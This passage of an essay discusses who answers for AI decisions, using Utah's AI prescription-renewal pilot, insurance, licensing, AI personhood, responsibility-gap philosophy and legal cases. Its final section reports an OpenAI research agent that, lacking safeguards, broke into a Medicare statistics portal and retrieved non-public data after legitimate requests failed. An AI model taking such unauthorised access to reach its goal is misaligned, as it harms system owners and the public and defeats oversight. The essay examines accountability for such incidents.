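| Who can lose a licence | Probably the doctor who approved it | Probably nobody, though Doctronic can lose its permission |

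The doctor who approved the renewal saw the answers that the system had gathered and had her own reasons for accepting them. She could answer for the renewal even under premise 5, that nobody can properly answer for a decision they did not make or control. In the last phase, no doctor will look at most renewals. Doctronic has promised to log every step of the system's decisions, so its staff could reconstruct what happened.

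The patient may find it harder to do so. The agreement exempts the system from a Utah rule that requires providers of remote care to keep medical records and make them available to patients, although other laws on health data still apply. Her own doctor may not know about the renewal. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that Doctronic does not alert the original prescriber and leaves that to patients. She can complain to the AI Office, which can question the company and end the pilot at any time, for any reason.

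The AI Office emphasises that every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, so that there is "an accountable practitioner behind every order". Its *Frequently Asked Questions* also assures patients that the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched". This is hard to reconcile with Schedule A of the signed agreement. There, the state's licensing division agreed not to enforce its laws on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a doctor whose only role in a renewal is as its named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. The Office's list of later changes to the agreement shows no change to this clause.

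The waiver probably does not protect a doctor who reads a case before approving the renewal, because she does more than lend her name. If she approves renewals without reading the cases, the woman with internal bleeding could still sue her, because the agreement does not affect patients' legal remedies, but the licensing division would not discipline her. The waiver is reasonable in that it would be harsh to end a doctor's career over a renewal she never saw. But patients who see a doctor's name on a prescription are likely to assume that she could lose her licence over it.

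A later pilot in Utah has the same problem. In October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne creams, and its chief executive said each prescription would carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it. Nolla met the medical board before the state approved its pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of its prescriptions. Patients will therefore have a reviewer the company did not pick, which Doctronic's patients lacked at first.

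### Malpractice insurance

Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its system to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relied on reporting by Politico. The signed agreement contains no insurance clause, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* now describes cover as a condition of taking part. A company must either buy insurance that covers harm from its AI or self-insure by paying claims out of its own funds. Applicants must also give the Office a copy of their policy.

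Liability insurance generally pays only what the policyholder legally owes. Doctronic once told users in its terms of service that it could not be liable for medical malpractice, and it capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Doctronic charges $4 a renewal, so a patient would have needed more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200. If a court had upheld these terms, even a generous policy would have paid the woman almost nothing.

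In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, drew attention to the disclaimers. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the denial of malpractice liability and lifting the cap for renewals. It reasoned that the company was in practice making the kind of clinical judgements for which patients can sue doctors. The Office now says publicly that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

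Insurance can also make a company more careful if the premium depends on its record. Suppose one renewal in 100,000 led to a payment of $500,000. Claims would cost an average of $5 per renewal, more than Doctronic charges for one. Halving the rate of such mistakes would cut the average cost to $2.50. Greater accuracy makes compensation cheaper to provide, though it does not make the system accountable. The incentive is weaker if the premium is flat, and an insurer has little evidence for setting a premium when a system is new.

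Some AI insurance is designed mainly for businesses that use AI systems. In 2025, the *Financial Times* described a policy from the start-up Armilla, sold through the Lloyd's of London insurance market. It might pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. The hospital's improved agent makes ten mistakes in 10,000 decisions when it works as expected, so such a policy would presumably pay nothing for them.

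### A maker that accepts liability

Doctronic's original terms contrast with those of IDx-DR, an older medical AI system that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. The FDA authorised it in April 2018. Staff at a family doctor's practice take the photographs, and the system either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year. No specialist has to check the result. The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the system's performance when practices use it as directed, and carries malpractice insurance.

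The company's founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, has argued that a family doctor should not be liable for a diagnosis she isn't qualified to check. The American Medical Association took a similar view in its 2019 policy that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for failures and misdiagnoses. This reasoning resembles premise 5, since it excuses the doctor for a diagnosis she didn't control. But under this approach the company answers for the system, which still makes the diagnosis.

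The maker also had a proper measurement of the risk it was taking on. In the trial that supported FDA authorisation, the system detected about 87% of the patients whom experts, reading more detailed images, judged to have more than mild disease, and missed about one in eight. Unlike Doctronic's 99.2%, this figure measures the system's answers against a standard of correctness.

A company that accepts liability may not have to pay every patient whose disease its system misses. If the system performs as well as its maker promised, a court might decide that it was not defective and that the maker was not negligent. But the patient knows whom to sue without having to work out whether the practice, the doctor or the manufacturer was at fault. Her protection still depends on the company staying solvent and keeping its promise to accept liability.

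### Licensing the system

Doctronic's permission already works somewhat like a licence. It covers one system and one set of tasks, and the state can take it away. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, a 2025 article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues proposed a real licence, with regulators treating some clinical AI less like a device and more like a new doctor. Device authorisation works well for a product with one fixed use, such as examining retinas, but is harder to apply to a system that can discuss almost any symptom and recommend a treatment.

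The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, includes physician-style licensing for AI systems among several long-term options. The FDA would evaluate a system's training, the state would monitor the system through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would continue to enforce professional standards afterwards.

Such a licence could work even if the system understood nothing about its duties. A regulator could limit the system to certain patients and drugs, inspect its records and suspend it if too many patients came to harm. Suspension would protect everyone who uses the system, whereas suspending a doctor protects only her own patients. But everyone would also lose the service on the same day, so a regulator might hesitate to suspend it.

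Regulators would also have to decide what they were licensing, because a company can replace the model behind its system overnight, whereas a doctor is still the same person after taking a course. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, raised this problem in her commentary on the Utah pilot. According to TechTarget, she was concerned about "scope creep", in which a company makes major changes to a tool that regulators or hospitals have already accepted, without facing the same scrutiny again. A licence could require new tests after each major change, so that a company could not use one version's good record to justify using an untested one.

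A doctor who loses her licence loses her profession and much of her income, but an AI system that lost its licence would only stop treating patients, and its owner would bear the financial loss. Sparrow, who held that only something that can suffer can be punished, would say the system had not been punished. Licensing would still protect patients and put pressure on the company, which may be enough for a regulator.

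### Legal personhood

A licensed AI system would still belong to someone else. Legal personhood would let it own property, make contracts and defend a lawsuit in its own name. The law already treats companies as persons, regardless of whether they have minds.

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could be a trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit. He began with a program that advises a human trustee, then imagined a trustee who routinely follows the program's advice, and finally a program that replaces the trustee. One objection was that the program could not compensate anyone for mismanaging the property, and Solum replied that it could carry insurance. Another was that it could not use judgement in situations nobody had foreseen. Whether this second objection holds depends largely on the particular system's abilities,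 which were very limited in 1992.

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. The non-binding resolution listed this as a long-term option alongside compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018. By October 2020 the Parliament had changed its position, stating in a new resolution on liability that AI systems have no legal personality.

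Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the main case against electronic persons in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They warned that people could use electronic personhood to shield themselves from liability. Suppose a hospital turned its AI agent into a legal person and gave it £5 million. If the agent owed £200,000 to each patient it wrongly discharged, the money would run out after 25 patients. The twenty-sixth would get nothing, even though the hospital had chosen the agent, profited from it and could easily afford to pay.

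Something similar happened to the creditors of the International Tin Council, through which a group of governments tried to support the price of tin. The council ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. The House of Lords held that the council was a separate legal person and that its member governments did not have to pay its debts, although the governments later paid part of them in a settlement.

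A legislature could prevent this by requiring electronic persons to carry enough insurance, or by keeping their owners liable too. The insurer or owner would then pay the patient, as they could without an electronic person, so it is hard to see what she would gain from the new legal status.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Joel Leibo and colleagues, treats personhood as a bundle of rights and obligations that a society can divide up to solve particular problems. An AI system might have a duty to pay for damage, for example, without having a right to vote or to go on existing. A society could impose that duty without first deciding whether the system was conscious. Courts have long done something similar with ships. Someone with a claim against a ship can have it seized in port, even if its owner is abroad.

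If nobody could trace an agent's owner, a court might likewise seize the agent's funds or have it shut down. The hospital's patients do not need this because they already know who owns the agent. The proposal could be more useful if many agents operate without a known owner, but it would have to avoid rewarding owners for disappearing. Letting victims claim against both the agent and any owner they could find would reduce that risk.

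Several American states have ruled out AI personhood. Idaho passed a law against it in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law covers animals, land and bodies of water as well as AI. Utah, which created its AI Office in the same year, lets an AI system renew prescriptions but forbids its public bodies to recognise the system as a person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also make owners and developers responsible for harm their systems cause.

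These laws may not stop a program from controlling a company that is itself a legal person. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that someone could form a limited liability company, write its operating agreement so that a program made its decisions, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no human members. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this, but a state that wants a human or a conventional organisation behind every agent may have to change its company law as well.

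### What patients and the public get

Insurance and a maker's acceptance of liability are most useful to a patient who has already been harmed, because they give her someone to claim against who can pay. The power to suspend a system doesn't help her, but it protects later patients. Higher premiums, lawsuits and the threat of losing permission can deter the people who run the company, since those people can change or withdraw the system. None of this requires the system itself to fear punishment. Someone who, like Masley, values accountability only for its effects could be satisfied with a well-designed combination of these measures.

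The patient may still not get an explanation. Insurers can settle a claim without anyone telling her why the system renewed her prescription, and settlements often require both sides to keep quiet. A regulator can learn what went wrong from a company's records without telling her. Legal personhood would not help either, since a system could have a bank account and be a party to a lawsuit and still misreport its reasons.

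Regulators could require explanations directly. Utah already requires each company to give pharmacists a direct line to a licensed professional it employs. It could extend that duty to patients, so that the woman who took apixaban could meet a doctor who had read the system's records and had to answer her questions. This would largely satisfy the answerable-party requirement, with Doctronic as the answerable party. But the doctor would still be explaining a decision she did not make, and a strict defender of premise 5 would object that she could not properly answer for it.

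## Whether anyone is responsible when no human made the decision

Premise 5 is that nobody can properly answer for a decision they did not make or control. Since 2004, philosophers have debated the closely related claim that machines that learn create responsibility gaps.

The debate is easiest to follow in a case where everyone has behaved well. A hospital tests its AI agent on 200,000 old cases, runs it alongside the doctors for a year and pays outsiders to look for faults. The agent goes into service with an error rate of one in a thousand. It then sends home a man with chest pain whom a competent doctor would have kept in hospital, and he has a heart attack that night. After weeks of work, engineers find that the agent disregarded his raised blood test because he also had a slow pulse, low potassium and a recent flu vaccination. No test case had combined these features, and nobody had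 any reason to test that combination.

### Learning machines and lost control

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with how people normally assign responsibility for machines. The manufacturer describes in a manual what the machine will do, and anyone who uses it as directed accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

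Machines that learn upset this arrangement, and the argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can control what happens.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while it is in use, so its makers and users cannot predict or control what it does in a particular situation.
3. It is therefore unjust to hold them responsible for what it does there.
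4. Unless the machine itself is responsible, nobody is.

One example is a Mars rover that photographs the ground, records how hard each stretch was to cross and chooses its route accordingly. It falls into a hole. The operator on Earth did not steer it there, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover relied on what it had learned since landing. In another example, a lift that adapts to a building's traffic strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so its makers cannot remove every mistake without stopping it from learning. Matthias adds that a statistic about how well most lifts perform does not answer the question of who is responsible, a point close to premise 4.

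Ordinary accidents are a problem for the argument. Matthias also describes a remote-controlled rover that falls into a hole during a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to reach it. Nobody is responsible for that loss either, and he is content for society to share it. He worries more about the learning rover mostly because a society that depends on such machines will have more and more losses of this kind.

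His medical example fits the argument less well. A program that looks for lung cancer rarely misses a tumour but raises more false alarms as a result. Matthias excuses the programmer for the false alarms because he did the best he could. That seems right, but the programmer has not lost control in the way that step 2 describes, because he chose which kind of mistake would be more common.

The hospital could avoid part of the problem by stopping its agent from learning after the tests. But Matthias also points out that nobody can tell what a neural network has learned by reading its connections, as they could read a program that someone wrote line by line. People can only test it, and 200,000 tests did not reveal how the agent would interpret a flu vaccination.

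### Sparrow's elimination argument

Sparrow reaches a similar conclusion in *Killer Robots* about weapons that choose their own targets. He imagines a weapon that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps because guarding them would take too many resources, and considers who could be responsible.

The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong people, the army accepted the risk. A weapon that learns may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks that blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

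The commanding officer seems a better candidate for responsibility, since an officer who orders artillery fire answers for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons. But if a weapon really selected its own targets, the officer would take the blame for choices he did not control. The only remaining candidate is the machine, which Sparrow rules out because nobody could punish it.

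Matthias thinks that modern societies cannot do without learning machines, but Sparrow concludes that armies must not use autonomous weapons. In his view, a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each death, and the dead soldiers' relatives are entitled to know who that person is and what reasons they had. He accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents in war, but he objects to a weapon that would make this normal.

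Sparrow considers each candidate for responsibility separately, but armies distribute responsibility among many people. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can therefore solve the problem of who is responsible.

Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers also raises doubt. Commanders do not fully control child soldiers, who can act independently but are too young to be responsible for what they do. Yet most people would hold a commander who sends a ten-year-old into a village with a rifle responsible for anyone the child shoots. The child's inability to bear responsibility makes the commander's conduct worse. If that is right, people can be responsible for choices they did not control, although this commander, unlike the hospital, did something wrong at the outset.

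*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) insists that responsibility must stay with the humans who decide when and how to use force. It adds that refusing to use AI may also be wrong if the AI could reasonably have reduced harm to civilians. An army that follows Sparrow's advice could therefore avoid a responsibility gap but kill more people.

### What is missing

"Nobody is responsible" could mean that there is nobody to blame, nobody who can explain what happened or nobody who took care beforehand. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four gaps:

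| Gap | What is missing | Example from a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Everyone involved has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to each other | The doctor on duty cannot tell a patient why the agent sent him home |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their actions to a public forum | A health ministry cannot tell parliament how a contractor's agent decides |
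| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, and the ability and will to fulfil it | A manager thinks only about the agent's technical benefits |

Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with culpability. In the careful hospital, there is a complete gap in culpability but none in active responsibility. The gap in moral accountability is partial, because the engineers eventually found out what had happened.

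Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that these gaps do not depend on machines that learn. The problem of many hands produces them in any large bureaucracy, and opaque AI makes them worse. They warn against relying on a purely technical or purely legal remedy. Software could explain the agent's decisions to the man, but he would still need a law to guarantee him compensation, and that law would not explain the decisions.

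Danaher had already separated compensation from punishment in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). Compensation is the easier problem, because legislatures can make companies pay without proof of fault or set up insurance funds. For punishment, Danaher cites psychological evidence that people want to punish wrongdoers in proportion to their blame, even when they lose something by doing so. When a robot injures someone, they will look for a culprit. But retributive blame requires at least recklessness or gross negligence, and a large team of careful programmers may be guilty of neither. People will then want to punish somebody when nobody deserves it, which Danaher calls the retribution gap.

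Danaher concedes that someone who believes in punishing only the deserving should see no gap here, since no guilty person goes free. He worries about scapegoats, and in the hospital the obvious one is the doctor on duty, who never saw the man. He also fears that companies could design robots to draw blame away from the company. In one study he cites, people blamed a delivery robot more when it had more autonomy and less when it explained what it was doing, so a manufacturer might gain from a robot that explained nothing. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) questions the desire for punishment, and argues that the intuitions behind it are a poor guide when a robot does harm and nobody is clearly to blame.

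### Control over a risk

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich replied to Sparrow in 2019 that commanders have enough control over an autonomous weapon to be at least partly responsible. Under his strict definition, a person controls an outcome if they could give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome occurs if they give it and does not occur if they don't.

A commander who sends a weapon to patrol a region does not control whether it bombs a particular building, because in slightly different circumstances it would have chosen another target. But the weapon can bomb something only if he gives the order, so Himmelreich concludes that the commander controls the risk of a bombing.

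This may look like a technicality, since "it bombs something or nothing" is true of whatever the weapon does. The point becomes more substantial over many decisions. If the hospital's agent wrongly discharges one patient in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent of each other, the probability of at least one mistake in 10,000 decisions is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.99995

Switching on the agent makes it practically certain that it will wrongly send somebody home, which the hospital could prevent by leaving it off. Nobody could have foreseen what the agent did to this man, but the hospital knew that it would do something similar to about ten people.

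Courts sometimes accept foresight at this general level. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys explored it, and a lamp fell in, causing an explosion that badly burned one of them. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Unlike the hospital, though, those workers had been careless.

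Porter, in a thesis on autonomous systems, similarly holds the people who delegated the decision responsible, even though they later had no control over it or knowledge of it. They are also blameworthy if their purpose did not justify the risk. On this view, the hospital is responsible for what happened to the man but probably not to blame, because its purpose was to avoid most of the 300 mistakes its doctors would have made.

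A defender of premise 5 can accept all of this and reply that the hospital is answering for its choice of agent, but the man asked about his discharge. The reply is fair, because Himmelreich shows only that someone controlled the risk to the man. It takes a further argument to show that they can answer for what the agent concluded about his blood test.

### Whether a gap would matter

Daniel Tigard denied in 2021 that technology creates a responsibility gap. He regards responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new kinds of entity. The man could demand an explanation from the hospital, for example, and a regulator could have the agent withdrawn, even if philosophers still disagreed about who deserved blame.

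Tigard is surely right that people's practices can change, but the change can be unjust. A hospital could easily get used to blaming whichever doctor was on duty. Matthias required knowledge and control to prevent this kind of unfairness, so someone who relaxes those conditions needs another way to tell fair blame from scapegoating.

In 2022, Peter Königs asked when responsibility gaps are supposed to occur and why anyone should be concerned about them. He was not convinced by worries about bad consequences or by Sparrow's argument about just war. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take the consequences more seriously. They argue that if people can always excuse themselves, they have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. But having to pay for mistakes can also make a hospital careful, as can insurance premiums, whether or not anyone deserves blame.

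Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reached a similar view in 2016 by comparing robots to bridges, which sometimes collapse although nobody is culpable. Society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would likewise accept robots if the robots reduce the overall risk, designers minimise the risk to each person, and failures are as rare as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes people can set reasonable standards of care for AI as they have for bridges, which is the hard question. Without an agreed standard, any hospital could claim to have been as careful as the one in this example.

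### Taking responsibility without control

Goetze, in the Blog of the APA post that begins with the IBM sheet, agrees that knowledge and control may both be missing but denies that this frees everyone from responsibility. Parents cannot always control or predict what their children do, but when a child breaks a window, other people expect the parents to apologise, explain how it happened, discipline the child and pay for the glass. The parents have a duty to *take* responsibility even though they did not break the window themselves, and this duty concerns what they should do next.

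This duty comes from what Goetze calls moral entanglement, a relationship that ties part of a person's identity to someone or something else. Parents are entangled with their children, citizens with their state and employees with their employer. In these relationships, it is often impossible to know how much one party's conduct contributed to the other's. Engineers are entangled with a system because building it was their professional work, and the staff who use it are entangled with it too. Both groups should explain its decisions, apologise for its mistakes and repair what they can.

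Bernard Williams, whom Goetze draws on, described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people will rightly tell him that he is not to blame, but they would think less of him if he agreed at once and drove on. The medical director of the careful hospital is in a similar position. She could truthfully tell the man that everyone followed the rules, but she should also meet him, apologise, and tell him what the engineers found and what the hospital has changed.

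However, a parent who explains why her son broke a window usually knows him well and can make him explain himself, whereas the director has only the engineers' report. Goetze recognizes this difficulty and holds that people should replace a system if they cannot explain its decisions. That would protect the man's claim to an explanation, but it could mean giving up the more accurate agent.

### A doctor's blameless mistake

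Doctors can also make mistakes for which nobody is to blame. Suppose the man sees a doctor instead, and his blood test is normal because a new medicine he takes hides the protein it measures, an effect nobody has discovered yet. The doctor sends him home, and he has the same heart attack. She could not have known, so nobody is to blame, but hardly anyone would conclude that doctors should stop making such decisions.

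Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap explains the difference, because it requires that a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. A doctor who ignored a raised blood test because of a flu vaccination would have been careless, so the agent's mistake leaves a gap in blame, unlike the misled doctor's. By this definition, none of the improved agent's ten mistakes described earlier left a gap. Any doctor would have been misled in six of the cases, and the hospital caused the other four mistakes by swapping blood tests and postponing a repair. Agents may well make strange mistakes more often than that, but a mistake does not leave a gap just because no human foresaw it.

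It is also hard to see why having no one to blame should count against the agent. If a careless doctor had made the decision instead, the man would have someone to blame, but his heart would be just as damaged.

Neither case has a culprit, but the man can question the doctor's reasons. She can tell him that his blood test was normal and that she relied on it, and he can see that this was sensible. At the hospital with the agent, there is no person whose reasons he can question. The engineers can tell him that a flu vaccination changed the agent's output, but nobody at the hospital ever thought that this was a good reason to send him home, and nobody will defend it.

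### What it takes to answer for a decision

Whether premise 5 is true therefore depends on what it means to answer for a decision. If it means deserving blame, the premise is plausible but gives little support to the human-decision requirement. Under premise 1, people have a claim to someone who is accountable, and a person can be accountable without deserving blame, as the misled doctor is.

If answering for a decision means explaining it, taking questions and making amends, someone can answer for a decision that no human made. The medical director, for example, could do all three. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) note that institutions may hold someone accountable who is not directly responsible for the harm, because that person has the money to pay, can provide explanations or holds a senior position.

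Premise 5 does single out AI agents if answering for a decision means giving one's own reasons for making it. But premise 1 does not require this much, and hospitals cannot always provide it even when a human decides. Suppose the doctor who sent the man home died before he complained. The head of the department would have to answer him from the doctor's notes, without having had any reasons of their own for the discharge. Few people would say that nobody at the hospital could properly answer him.

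A defender of premise 5 could reply that the notes, unlike a log of an agent's calculations, record reasons a person once held and would have defended. That difference is real, but the requirement is then only that a decision rest on reasons somebody at the hospital can understand and is prepared to defend. An agent could meet it by discharging patients under the department's own rule, though not by sending people home because of a flu vaccination.

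## Companies and public bodies that answer for automated decisions

A large hospital already answers for decisions that its directors know nothing about. If a nurse gives a patient the wrong dose, the patient complains to the hospital, which investigates, apologises and pays compensation. If the hospital could answer in the same way for an automated decision to discharge a patient, it would meet the requirement that someone be answerable, and anyone who still insisted on a human decision would have to explain what that would add.

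### Vicarious liability and the missing wrongdoer

English courts hold an employer vicariously liable for a wrong if the wrongdoer was an employee, or in a position much like an employee's, and the wrong was closely connected with the job. In 2016, the UK Supreme Court held the supermarket chain Morrisons liable for a petrol station attendant who attacked a customer he was supposed to be serving. In 2020, it held that Morrisons was not liable for an internal auditor who posted the payroll details of almost 100,000 colleagues online, because he was pursuing a grudge against the company.

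Judges justify vicarious liability, which holds employers liable for their employees' wrongs, by saying that the employer profits from the work, creates the risk by having people do it and can usually insure against the harm. These reasons apply equally to a hospital that has an AI agent do the work. But vicarious liability requires someone else to have committed a wrong, and the law does not regard software as capable of committing one.

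This could matter to the man whom the careful hospital's agent sent home partly because of his flu vaccination. The hospital would have to pay for a doctor's negligence if she had made that decision. Because the agent made it, no employee was negligent, and the man may receive no compensation unless a court extends the non-delegable duty in *Woodland* to software.

In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission proposed that an organisation using autonomous technology in place of a human helper should be liable for the technology as it would have been for the helper. To decide whether the technology had performed badly, courts would at first compare it with a human. Once machines outperformed people, courts would compare it with other available machines. The organisation would then have to meet a higher standard as those machines became more accurate.

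### Many hands

Bovens took the phrase "problem of many hands" from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who wrote in 1980 about the moral responsibility of public officials. Thompson rejected two common ways of assigning responsibility for a decision that many officials had shaped. One is to blame the person at the top, but that person often had little to do with the decision, and accepting responsibility can become a ritual that has no consequences for the leader. The other is to blame the whole organisation, but this ignores the difference between the official who designed a bad policy and the clerk who typed it.

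Thompson preferred to judge each official by what they had contributed knowingly and without being forced. This is fair to the officials but hard on a person they have harmed, such as the man with chest pain, who would have to find out what the hospital's managers, its engineers and the agent's outside testers had each done. If the hospital is accountable as an organisation, he can complain to it and leave it to trace the individual contributions, which it needs to do anyway to prevent the next mistake.

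In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's problem of many hands to computing, describing it as one of four barriers to accountability. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987 through a combination of software errors, poor testing and misplaced confidence in the machine. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, think machine learning has made this problem worse, because developers now build on general-purpose models that other companies trained. If such a model harms a patient, its maker can blame the hospital for misusing it, and the hospital can blame the maker for not explaining its limits.

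Another barrier to accountability is the habit of treating "bugs" as a natural hazard, like bad weather. Statistical systems make this excuse more plausible because people expect them to be wrong some of the time. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94%. If it performs as promised, its developers can attribute any mistake to the expected 6%.

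People can also use the computer as a scapegoat, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The remaining barrier is ownership without liability, where companies profit from software but disclaim responsibility for what it does, as Doctronic did in its original terms. *Who's accountable when your AI health assistant gets it wrong?*, an opinion piece in the Australian medical publication The Medical Republic, reports that the terms of use for AI assistants cap liability at $100 for OpenAI and Anthropic and $500 for Google, although people use these assistants for diagnosis and treatment.

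### Moffatt v Air Canada

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a passenger could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on the ticket. It also linked to a page on the site stating that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer, flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and then applied for the reduction. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused to refund the difference in fare and offered a $200 voucher.

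Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who heard the case, understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. In February 2024, he found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

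Because Rivers regarded the chatbot's answer as the airline's own misleading statement, he did not need to find a careless employee or treat the chatbot as one. But he still had to find that the airline had been careless, so the same reasoning might not help a patient of the careful hospital.

The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so Moffatt won without learning why the chatbot had given the wrong answer. The lack of an explanation hardly matters for a fare refund, but it would matter more to a patient who wanted to know why a hospital had sent him home.

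### The Automated Vehicles Act

Air Canada learned that it was responsible only after something had gone wrong. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which applies in Great Britain, the government authorises a car to drive itself only if a company, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, first takes responsibility for how it drives. The company must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for the way it drives, but still has other duties, such as insuring the car and taking over when it gives proper warning.

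Suppose such a car runs a red light and hits a cyclist. Under a 2018 Act, the cyclist can claim from the car's insurer without proving that anyone was at fault, and the insurer can try to recover the money from the company. The government can require the company to hand over information, fine it, order it to put things right or withdraw the car's authorisation. Government inspectors can investigate the crash, but their purpose is to prevent future crashes, not to assign blame. A company that withholds safety information or gives false information commits a crime, and the penalty is heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

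The cyclist therefore has an insurer to compensate her, while the government questions and punishes the company on behalf of the public. Nobody at the company steered the car through the red light, but the company applied for permission to put the car on the road, so it has little basis for claiming that it did not expect to be held responsible. Matthias worried about blaming people for what they could not foresee, but that objection applies much less to a responsibility that a company accepts voluntarily and in advance.

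The Act also keeps accuracy separate from accountability, in line with premise 4. Authorised cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but a company that meets this standard must still answer for the crashes that remain. The government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027, so it is too early to know how readily regulators will use these powers. The cyclist has little chance to question the company and may have to rely on the inspectors for an explanation.

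### OpenAI before the Australian parliament

In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. These details come from *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline that Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, compiled from documents tabled in parliament. The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, retrieved non-public data, and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

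OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but OpenAI did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, when it emailed an address where members of the public can report security problems. The agency's staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

The main public forum was a parliamentary committee on AI with 12 members from the Labor and Liberal parties and the independents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear. The company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who opened with an apology at the hearing in Sydney on 6 October (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable" (Information Age,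 *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

Kwon said that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that when a member asked why the company had not contacted ministers directly, he said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and looked for their technical counterparts. He accepted that this was a mistake. He said OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests and had told New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

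By Bovens's definition, this was a real account, because OpenAI explained itself, took questions from people it had not chosen and heard their judgement. Kwon was better placed to answer for the company's decisions than for the break-in to the portal, which nobody at OpenAI had decided on. People there had decided to run the agent without the usual safeguards, to wait for four weeks and to write to a public inbox, and the company could give reasons for those decisions and say which had been bad.

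The hearing was much weaker on consequences, as OpenAI had suffered little beyond bad publicity. In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had said that an inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI with a crime, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). By November, the federal police had received no formal report of a crime, had opened no investigation and saw no need for further action.

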